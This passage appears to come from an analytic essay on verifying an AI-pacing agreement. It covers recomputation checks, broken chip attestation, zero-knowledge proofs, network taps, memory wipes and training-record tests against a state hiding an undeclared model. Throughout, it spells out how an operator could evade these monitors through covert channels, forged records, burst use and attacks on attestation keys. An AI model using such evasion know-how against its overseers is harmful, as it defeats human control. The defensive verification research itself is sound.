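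Both checks need the declared weights. The seed check also needs the exact code that picks tokens, and the team had not tested it on speculative decoding, a speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. A member of the public can already try the seed check on an open model by asking for answers at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect. But a provider could use the declared model for those requests and a worse one for everybody else's.

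### Reproducing every bit

A statistical test has to tolerate some disagreement, and a careful operator could hide something inside that tolerance, such as a coded message or a little undeclared work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that the tolerance is mostly unnecessary. Rounding errors look random, but in nearly every case they follow from conditions that an operator can write down:

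- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that the chips actually load
- how the operator has divided the model among chips
- the version of every piece of software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the fifth adds one whole number to the log for each step. (If the server mixes the reading of new prompts with the writing of answers, it must log which requests were doing which, and their lengths.)

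Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on Nvidia GPUs, using two unmodified standard software packages. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models compressed to whole-number formats, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. Their software used "atomic" additions, in which many parts of the chip add to one running total in whatever order they finish. For another affected model, using a different routine for the same job fixed the problem. An agreement could reasonably ban atomic additions on monitored chips.

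Inspectors do not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia types: the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. In one test on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the leading systems. The repeated-run tests did include such models. Cankaya has not tried the program on other makers' chips.

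Rechecking a sample of requests would take few processors compared with the 1,000 AI chips that run the service. Cankaya estimated the work of rechecking 3,200 typical requests a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the size of Model 3. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three high-end server processors, and imitating the GPU's rounding would multiply that by at least ten, to about 30 or more. Much longer requests and ten times as many samples would push the total into the thousands.

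An exact check gives a pass or fail result and catches any substitution that changes the numbers, including a lightly compressed copy. It can sometimes reveal an extra request that B slipped into a batch, because the different batch size alters the rounding, but this signal is unreliable. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the rounding when a model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4 uses software designed so that batch size never affects it.

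Because the exact check is so strict, an engineer in B who installs a new software library and forgets to log it will fail just as a thief would. Cankaya found that moving between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. It would make sense to run the exact check first, then use a DiFR-style score on the failures to distinguish small slips from the use of a different model.

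Either kind of recomputation needs B's weights, which inspectors cannot take away. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking on the operator's premises, inside an enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. As the model runs, ordinary chips store its internal values at the boundaries between groups of layers and send hashes of them to the client. The client later picks a group, and the enclave loads only that group's weights, repeats its part of the calculation and tells the client whether the check passed. The enclave checks one group at a time because a large model does not fit inside it. But the paper does not cover attacks on enclaves, which State A would have to assume B might try.

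### Certificates signed by the chip

If the hardware were trustworthy enough, nobody would need to repeat any computation. A manufacturer can build a secret key into each chip and publish a matching key for checking the chip's signatures. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software it loads and signs the hash, a process called attestation. Approved software can then hash the weights, the prompt and the output, and put the three hashes in a signed certificate. Inspectors would check the signature and whether the weights' hash is h3. Chip makers sell the protected mode this relies on as confidential computing.

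Such a certificate would reveal any change to the weights file on that chip, however small, without inspectors handling the file. But this works only if the secret key stays secret, and researchers have extracted such keys at least twice. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack recovered signing keys from Intel's SGX enclaves, which would let an attacker forge attestations. TEE.fail, announced in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers, including keys for signing attestations. It then used those keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing as well.

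TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine. This reduces the risk for a company renting servers from a reputable cloud provider, but not for State A, because B owns the building. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that attestation on Nvidia's H100 is available now but does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Baker and colleagues say that on-chip features give the most direct view of what a chip is doing, but they also list "severe security challenges", including suppliers that one side does not trust. If a company in State A made the chips, B may suspect a back door, and if B made them, A may suspect that B kept copies of the keys. Chips that are too insecure might have to be replaced.

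Commercial AI services have barely begun to offer ways to check which model is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classified twenty ways of governing AI while it runs and reviewed what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provided. Amazon and Google rent out protected computing environments, but neither extended the protection to its main service for running AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such protection. None of the four offered a hardware certificate for each output. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning, but the companies make these signatures themselves, so they prove nothing about the weights to an outsider who distrusts the company. Ansari estimated that attestation of the running system was two or three years from general use, and that certificates for individual outputs were five to ten years away.

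Ansari also rated the twenty mechanisms against different opponents. Against a state that runs its own data centres, seventeen were inadequate and three, including attestation, were "partial". These are largely one researcher's judgements (a second person rated seven of the twenty), and they assume a state outside any platform that regulators can reach. An agreement that put inspectors and their equipment inside B's buildings would make verification more likely to succeed, but I still would not rest the case against B on certificates alone.

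### Proofs that hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs no trusted chip, and B's weights never leave B's computers. B generates a file that anyone can check to confirm that the committed weights produced a given output from a given prompt. The file reveals nothing else about the weights.

1. B commits to the weights.
2. B runs the model and keeps every intermediate number.
3. B encodes those numbers as polynomials and commits to them too. Two different polynomials of limited degree disagree at almost every point, so one false number anywhere spoils the encoding almost everywhere.
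4. A hash of the commitments picks random points that B could not have predicted. B supplies the values there, and the verifier checks that they obey the rules of the model's arithmetic.

The verifier checks only a few points, but the chance of fooling it is tiny. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the error of one such system at about 1 in 2^103.

Until recently, proofs of inference were impractically slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models. Three new systems appeared in November. Anthropic released FlashProve and, in *Progress on provable inference for large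 language models* (2026), named checks on AI pacing requirements as a possible use. Solberg's Sable followed, as did a variant described in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

| System | Model proved | Cost of proving | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters (16 billion used per token) | 70 to 95 times ordinary inference | About 19 MB | Yes |
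| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times; 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds of GPU time | About 8 MB | Designed to, but part of the secrecy argument is unfinished |

B would insist on a proof system that hides its model's weights, because Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them. The overhead for FlashProve is reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). At that overhead, proving everything that Model 3's 1,000 chips produce would take another 70,000 to 95,000 chips, and B has only 50,000 in total. Proving one answer in a thousand would take 70 to 95 chips, which B could spare.

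The systems also differ in what they prove. Sable covers every token of a reply, including those picked at random, and the decision to stop. FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a stretch of text. According to Solberg, it does not check randomly picked tokens, and it accepts a reply that somebody has cut short as one the model ended there. Inspectors looking for M would want a proof that covers the whole reply, as Sable's does.

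Sable and FlashProve both need a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the proof depends on exactly defined rounding. B would have to run that version in daily use. If it ran the ordinary version and proved the whole-number one afterwards, the proof would cover only a calculation done for the inspectors. Conversion also makes the model somewhat worse. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same first choice of token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, although two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Song's system is meant to work with ordinary serving software, which would remove the need for conversion if the system can handle large models with acceptable overhead.

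A rougher test might suit the problem of M better. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the operator commits to all the model's intermediate values but reveals only a few. The verifier picks one value in the final layer and checks that the declared weights would produce it from the values feeding into it. The verifier then picks one of those input values and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the prompt. Checking isolated values would be less effective because two models' calculations often diverge only in the late layers.

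Compared with full proofs, this cuts the operator's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker because it applies only to a model that behaves very differently from the declared one, though M is a very different model from Model 3. The evidence that a cheating operator cannot forge convincing values comes from experiments with a few kinds of attack. The opened values also reveal something about the model, but the auditing environment could keep them private.

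### When B shows only genuine answers

For State B, exact recomputation looks like the best main method. It takes little compute, works on hardware B already owns, and would detect answers from M presented as Model 3's. Proofs could cover any model whose weights B won't allow into an auditing environment, and certificates could add more evidence where the chips support them.

B would do better to stop relabelling M's answers and keep them out of the records instead. M would fit in the memory of eight of the 1,000 chips. The other 992 would run Model 3 and produce correctly labelled answers, which would match bit for bit when recomputed and support a valid proof. Inspectors could notice the missing eight only by comparing the recorded work with everything that all 1,000 chips could have done.

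## Checking that declared data centres run nothing else

Ruling out unrecorded work, such as M running on eight of Site 1's chips, is subgoal 2.A in Baker and colleagues' framework. To do this, inspectors need evidence other than B's own records. They can get some from the data centre's cables, and some from physical limits on how much work the chips can do and how much their memory can hold.

### Hashing the traffic

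A network tap copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable. Cankaya would isolate the chips in groups called pods, and put a tap on every link between a pod and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya wrote with four colleagues in June 2026, gives a detailed design for the device. The two sides would negotiate the size of a pod. Suppose the 1,000 chips that run Model 3 form one. A single request would then go through the system like this:

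1. A user's question reaches Site 1 in encrypted form. B's gateway decrypts it and sends it through the tap into the pod. Model 3 writes a reply, which leaves by the same route.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that B could use to smuggle out a message, such as padding and port numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because B could hide a message in their timing. Where a field has to be random, both sides contribute to the random number, so neither controls it.
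3. The tap hashes the packets in groups of a fixed size, without knowing where a reply begins or ends. Suppose each group has 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two replies run to 120 and 70 tokens. One hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, gives B an identical copy of the signal. B recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
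5. B stores the content and keeps a log of what each run of hashes contains, such as a reply from Model 3 or a file download.
6. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. B enters the matching content and log entries into the auditing environment, where computers check the content against the hashes, piece the replies back together and rerun Model 3.

These records block the simplest way of hiding M, which is to run it in the pod and send its answers out through a tapped cable. The tap hashes the answers, so B has to account for those bytes in its log. If B logged them as Model 3's work, recomputation would not reproduce them. The tap hashes incoming traffic too, so B would also have to explain the terabyte that entered the pod when it loaded M's weights.

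Hashing packets in groups of 100 also protects B's secrets, because the verifier can't feasibly guess the contents of a whole group. A language model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash every possible token and see which hash matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month.

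B has to store a lot of content, but it can afford to. On pessimistic assumptions, 100,000 GPUs would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year, and the drives to hold it would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. B has half as many chips, so its drives would cost about €11 million.

### How many records to check

Inspectors don't have to recompute everything. If a share p of the records is false, and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

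P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose M produced 0.1 per cent of B's recorded work, but the records named another model. Then 1,000 checks would have a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and 3,000 checks a 95 per cent chance. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for that 95 per cent chance whether B had logged ten million requests or ten billion, and they could spread them over a month at 100 a day.

| Records checked | 1% are false | 0.1% are false | 0.016% are false |
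|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 15% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 38% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 80% |

The last column is closer to B's situation, because eight chips are 0.016 per cent of its 50,000. If M produced that share of the records, inspectors would need about 18,700 checks for a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one of M's records, which is still feasible for an automated system.

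Inspectors need so few checks that they could use even slow methods. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs running zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, a verifier overseeing 200,000 GPUs could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of their work was false.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they missed half of them, 3,000 checks would have a 78 per cent chance, rather than 95 per cent, of detecting false records that made up 0.1 per cent of the total.

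A moderate chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a "covert adversary", a party that wants to cheat without being caught. Such a party gives up when the chance of exposure, multiplied by the harm exposure would do it, exceeds what it hopes to gain. B would have to escape detection every month. At 1,000 checks a month, its risk of being caught is 63 per cent in one month and 95 per cent over three.

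But all of this depends on M's work being recorded. If B runs M without any of its output crossing a tap, p is zero, so no number of checks will detect M.

### Ways around the tap

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. A phone, a hidden radio or an engineer carrying a drive could defeat them. Cankaya's design therefore assumes a closely guarded building:

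- Someone continuously monitors who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch.
- Sensors watch for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers.
- The two sides monitor the taps' cabling and the outer perimeter, and inspect random samples of the optical parts.
- Neither side trusts a chip it did not make, so each checks the other's devices with its own.

These are demanding conditions for a rival's AI data centres, and probably harder to negotiate than the taps. Cankaya does not expect even a well-guarded building to be perfectly sealed. He thinks keeping hidden signals below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

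That would be enough to stop somebody stealing a model, since M's weights would take about 250 years to leak out at 1 kilobit per second. But text is much smaller. At about four bytes per token, the same connection could carry 31 tokens of M's answers per second, which is faster than anybody reads, so a few of B's analysts could still use M.

B could also encode M's answers in the small differences that statistical recomputation tolerates in Model 3's replies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second for 200,000 busy GPUs in the worst case. At that rate, the 1,000 chips at Site 1 could send 200 kilobits, or about 6,000 tokens of M's text, per second. Bit-exact recomputation would remove most of this capacity, which is a stronger reason to insist on it than its ability to tell M from Model 3. Faked hardware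 failures could carry only about 1 kilobit a day across the 200,000 GPUs.

The design does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre, since users' prompts can contain anything. A tap at the edge of a pod makes the results of hidden computation hard to extract, but does not detect the computation itself. M could still spend a month on research inside the pod and send out a page of conclusions.

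Taps on the cables inside a pod would be closer to the computation, but they would have to handle much more data, most of it intermediate numbers instead of words. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects inspectors would have to sample this traffic, and estimates the upfront cost at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's cost. But if M ran on a single eight-chip server, its internal traffic might never reach a cable between servers.

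### Adding up the computing

Compute accounting asks whether the declared work is enough to explain what the chips were doing. It could reveal M even if nothing left the pod. Baker and colleagues describe three signs of a large hidden workload:

- The declared work seems to have taken longer than it should.
- The chips drew more power than the declared work needed.
- Detailed physical measurements, such as temperature or electromagnetic signals, do not match the declared work.

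To see how precise the time check is, suppose inspectors examine all of B's chips for a month. The figures are illustrative. B's 50,000 chips have 36 million chip-hours available in 30 days. B declares 5 × 10^25 operations. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at best, and B says that it achieves 40 per cent of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The declared work then explains:

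5 × 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

That leaves almost 1.3 million chip-hours unexplained, equivalent to about 1,780 chips running all month. But if B's true efficiency was 44 per cent, the declared work needed only 31.6 million chip-hours, and the gap grows to about 6,160 chips. If it was 38.6 per cent, there is no gap.

Each percentage point of efficiency therefore corresponds to roughly 1,200 chips. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the verification startup Lucid Computing, cites efficiencies of 38 to 43 per cent for the training of Meta's Llama 3. Over that range, the unexplained computing in this example varies from nothing to the equivalent of about 5,100 chips. M needs only eight chips, so to notice them in the monthly total, inspectors would have to know B's efficiency to within about 0.006 of a percentage point.

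Recomputation could narrow the uncertainty, because a bit-exact check can confirm how many requests a chip was handling together, which is a good guide to how busy it was. B would then find it harder to pass off efficient work as inefficient. But Cankaya's draft leaves compute accounting largely open, pending unpublished work by others. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the basic tasks of predicting the best efficiency a given workload could reach and how much power it should draw.

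Checking smaller units would probably help more than measuring the total more precisely. Eight chips are 0.016 per cent of B's stock, but 0.8 per cent of the block at Site 1 and the whole of one server. If inspectors require an account of each server, B has to explain what that one was doing. B could plausibly say that it was broken. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, so a stock of 50,000 chips would have about one failure every hour.

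Inspectors could expose that excuse by measuring power. Chips of this type draw about 700 watts each under full load, so the eight running M would use around 5.6 kilowatts. Nobody would notice that in a total of 35 megawatts, but a meter on the supposedly broken server would show it. B might then run M only in short bursts on working servers, between declared jobs. Inspectors would need detailed timings as well as power readings to find those bursts, and normal pauses would produce false alarms.

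Compute accounting is therefore much better at detecting large-scale cheating than occasional use of a finished model. If B diverted 10,000 chips to train a successor to M, it would find the gap hard to explain.

### Wiping the memory

A tap cannot record M's weights entering a pod if they were already there. B could load M before inspectors installed the taps and leave it on a disk until needed. If inspectors first had B erase everything in the pod, and proved that it had done so, any model found there later must have come through a tap or past the guards.

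B could falsely claim to have erased its memory, so the verifier needs a test. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with a test called proof of secure erasure. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If B had kept M in part of the memory, it would lack some of the numbers and would have to recalculate them when asked.

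The verifier sets a time limit too short for a machine to recalculate a missing number. Amodo assumed that a message and its reply take 1 millisecond. The processor it tested could perform about 40,900 hashes in that time, and Amodo arranged the numbers so that recalculating a missing one takes at least 65,536 hashes. A machine that gives the right answer in time must therefore have had the number stored.

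Filling the memory this way takes a lot of calculation. In Amodo's first version, the machine had to generate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it kept, and filling 130 gigabytes would have taken about 61 hours. Splitting the memory into chunks sharply reduced the amount of calculation. Amodo estimated from measurements on H200 hardware that it could wipe one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system in 43 minutes, not counting the disks.

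Wiping the disks is the slowest step. Amodo's test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second, but it averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that speed, wiping the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Doing this every month would take up over 3 per cent of B's computing time, so inspectors would probably reserve full wipes for the start of an agreement and for occasional spot checks. Amodo is also considering data centres that keep their storage separate from the computing trays.

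A wipe always leaves some memory intact, because the machine needs software to carry it out. Amodo expects to reduce this remainder to less than 1 gibibyte (about a gigabyte). If that holds for each server, the 125 eight-chip servers at Site 1 would retain at most 125 gibibytes, far too little to hold M even when compressed. But across B's 6,250 servers, the remainder would add up to several terabytes. A wipe is therefore more convincing when a pod is small and its servers cannot exchange data with the rest of the site.

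All the memory in a pod also has to be full at the same time, or B could move M from one disk to another ahead of the wipe. Amodo has carried out the erasure only on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of main memory and an attached drive. It has not yet worked out how to wipe other devices that hold data, such as network switches.

Cankaya suggests a lighter test that inspectors could run between wipes. At random moments, they would request pieces of the model that B says is in a server's memory, and time the reply. Main memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast disk takes several microseconds. The timing might show that Model 3 is loaded where B says it is. But as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated over a network that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's.

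### Limiting traffic between chips

Some proposals cap how much data can pass between groups of chips, without examining its content. In large-scale training, many copies of a model process different examples and must repeatedly combine their updates to the weights. In inference, separate copies don't need to exchange data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that, for a model with 671 billion parameters, a group of chips needs to exchange around 100 gigabytes per second in training but only about 1 megabyte per second in inference.

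They tested the idea on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training produced an average of 1 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the servers, while answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at 700 kilobytes. A training method that combines the adjustments only once every 500 steps cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which stood out clearly.

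The test used small models, and the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify the readings, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which involves a great deal of inference and relatively little conventional training, might stay under the limit.

Even a secure version would not show which model was running, because running either M or Model 3 is inference and the traffic would look much the same. But loading a model onto the chips can exceed the limit, which could make the method more useful against a thief. At 1 megabyte per second, M's terabyte would take over 11 days to load. Model 3's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours, so honest operators would need an exemption. As one option, Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention sending the weights first to a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm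 that they are allowed before passing them on. In State B, that server could compare each file's hash with the approved list, so a limit meant to stop training would also control which models enter a pod.

Lucid Computing proposes a stronger barrier to training, called traffic shaping. Each pod would be about one rack of 72 GPUs, with its outside link capped at 1 gigabit per second, and a router would send each request to a randomly chosen pod. Pods working together on a training run then couldn't exchange much data or reliably reach one another. Lucid estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as much computing time as usual. That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis and depends on the details of the setup. For example, it might fall to about 25 times if the operator could choose which pods sat behind which router.

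The design uses ordinary network equipment and does not require inspectors to see weights or users' data, so countries could probably adopt it sooner than recomputation. It would do little to stop B from using M. The rack in Lucid's example has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough for 13 copies of M, and at 1 gigabit per second B could load a copy in a little over two hours. B might even be able to train M further inside a single rack, since by Lucid's figures full training takes 8 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 8 to 16 terabytes for M. Lucid excludes training that fits inside one pod and leaves it to later checks by recomputation.

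### What the pilots have tested

Researchers have built several of these parts, but nobody has yet shown that a complete system can withstand a determined state. Amodo Design reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the statistical form of recomputation, on a rack of H200s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has already prototyped physical taps, as well as a bandwidth limiter for individual trays that runs on network cards with their own processors. *Fides*, an open-source project, provides a software tap that hashes packets, so that others can test the method without special hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes a device that its designers have not yet built, though they expect a small team of engineers to need only a few months to make a demonstration model.

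Amodo has also published a status report on the 17 pieces of engineering that taps and recomputation would need. It rated only four as active, according to Fides, and called the outlook for memory wipes uncertain. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises the weakest areas. Work was behind schedule on the security of the recomputation servers, the reporting of results, the inspection of installed taps and the physical security of sites, and attempts to break the recomputation system had not started.

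Lucid's own project is meant to supply such attacks. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 GPUs each at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The servers will continue to do real work. Lucid wants to verify claims about where the chips are, how the operator is using them, and which model they have loaded. The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and will publish the results even if the system fails. The attackers aim to forge chip certificates, falsify power readings and hide network routes, among other things. The project has 18 months to produce a tested design.

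The claim about which model is loaded is the most relevant to M. But Lucid will check it with certificates signed by the hardware, a method researchers have already broken, so the attacks on those certificates may be the most informative part of the trial.

Power measurement is still far from being able to find a small deployment in a large total. Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent. On one eight-chip server, that is an error of less than one chip, so inspectors could tell a busy server from an idle one. Across all of B's chips, the same percentage error would equal 5,000 chips, more than 600 times as many as M needs. Lucid acknowledges that nobody knows how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips, and says the hardest parts will be the number of monitoring devices and making sure each is properly installed.

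## Checking where a declared model came from

State B could also stop hiding M and declare it as its own ninth model. B would then pass all the checks described so far, because its only lie would be about who trained M.

An agreement can close this gap by letting a party run a model at scale only if it has declared a checkable record of the model's training. Baker and colleagues call this training-history requirement an "origin constraint". Under it, B has to show how it made the model, so State A no longer needs evidence of a theft.

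A training record contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, the code and the checkpoints. Someone who copied only the finished weights of a trillion-parameter model has none of this. To pass the model off as their own, they would have to forge a record that ends in exactly those weights.

### Testing a training record

Shavit's scheme for monitoring chips depended on telling real records from forged ones, but left the method open. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) supplied a set of tests. A good record has to be faithful, meaning that the training it describes produces the declared checkpoints, and unique, meaning that nobody could feasibly find a different record that ends in the same weights. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because B could declare that training began with M's finished weights and stopped immediately.

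To rule this out, the trainer must take its starting weights and the order of its data from a random seed, which it calculates from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r)

Here d1 to dn are the pieces of training data, H is the hash function, and r is a number the trainer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. Changing one bit of the data produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. B has to fix the data before it knows the order, so it can't design data that steers the weights towards M.

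Inspectors can then test faithfulness by repeating part of the training. They load one checkpoint, train on the recorded data up to the next, and compare the result with the checkpoint B declared:

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance the weights moved

Rounding causes a small error even in a genuine record. The method also takes a lot of computing. Model 3 has 500 checkpoints from 43 days on 4,000 chips, so rerunning one segment would take about three and a half days in an auditing environment with 100 chips. B would have to say that M took 434 days on the same chips, so rerunning one of its segments would take 35 days. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could repeat a chosen segment on its own chips, saving checkpoints more often, so that inspectors only have to rerun a short piece.

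Reruns can also miss a record that is false at a single point. If B attached M to the end of a genuine training run, and inspectors reran 10 of 500 segments, they would have a 2 per cent chance of picking the join. They need a test cheap enough to use on every segment, and Choi and colleagues found one in how models remember. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measured it with the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text:

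memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on a piece of training text

In a genuine training record, the model's memorisation of each segment of data should peak at the first checkpoint after it trains on that segment. Researchers found this pattern when they trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also found it in Pythia, a family of open research models, where it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. They then forged some of the GPT-2 records.

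| Forgery | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| Joining two training runs | The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints had no memory of the data before it |
| Smoothing the jump with artificial checkpoints | The artificial checkpoints did not remember the data that had supposedly produced them |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | The memory test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far, and a rerun confirmed the mismatch |
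| Claiming more data than the model saw | The memory test flagged even small omissions |

The memory and seed tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. For Model 3, that is three weeks on 100 chips, not counting any reruns. Passing off M would be harder than any of these forgeries. B would need to have trained another trillion-parameter model with the same internal layout even to join M to a run of its own.

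These results are encouraging, but GPT-2 is about 8,000 times smaller than M, and there is no proof that the tests would catch a cleverer forgery. They miss small amounts of extra data added in a few segments. They also do not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training, so nobody can calculate a seed from the data in advance. Leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the uniqueness test does not work for an important part of a modern record.

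Baker and colleagues worry that the code could be faked as well as the data. A program labelled "training" might load finished weights hidden in its data. They suggest requiring the code to follow the ordinary structure of training, in which each update depends on the model's errors, and checking whether performance improves at the usual rate. They are unsure which combination of tests would be enough.

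No test of this kind would catch B if it had stolen the entire record, because the record would be genuine. But B would have had to steal much more data than the model alone, since 500 checkpoints of M would fill 500 terabytes. B would also have to say when its chips did the training, and inspectors who were already accounting for those chips at the time could contradict B's account.

### Proving training without revealing it

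All these tests require B to bring its data, code and weights into an auditing environment. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid that, but proving training takes even more computation than proving inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the available systems. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, it takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a low-compute kind of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights alone. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for full training, proving Model 3's history in 43 days would take 4 million chips.

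One way to reduce the computation is to prove how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "proof of training" in which the trainer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. But this only establishes how good the model is. M is a good model, so it would pass regardless of who trained it.

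In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving random samples of the training itself. In State B, it would work like this:

1. Before training, B publishes a hash that covers its training plan, its data and its starting weights.
2. At every step, B's chips hash some of the intermediate values in each layer. Network taps hash the traffic between servers, which makes it hard for B to invent values for a run that never happened.
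3. The verifier picks a step, and B repeats it on its own chips.
4. B proves that randomly chosen values from that step follow from the plan. If 1 per cent of the values in a calculation were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss all of them about once in 10^20 tries.

The paper estimates that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, mostly from making the chips give identical results every time. It estimates that a deployable prototype could be ready in about 36 months, but lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight, was computed correctly for a model with even a million parameters. This presumably refers to proofs in the chips' own arithmetic, since the fine-tuning proofs already handle backward passes in a simplified arithmetic. The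 design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or training spread over several data centres, so it would leave out most of today's leading systems.

### Comparing weights

A lineage test checks whether B's ninth model derives from a particular model of A's. The most reliable kind compares the models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that works because training starts from random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with their neurons, the small units inside each layer, in unrelated positions, whereas a copy keeps its parent's arrangement even after a lot of further training. The test pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other and measures how often the pairs are in the same position. It gives a p-value, the probability of a match at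 least this close if the models were unrelated.

The team tried the test on 21 open models with the same design. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test detected all 69, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor Llama 2, an increase of more than a third.

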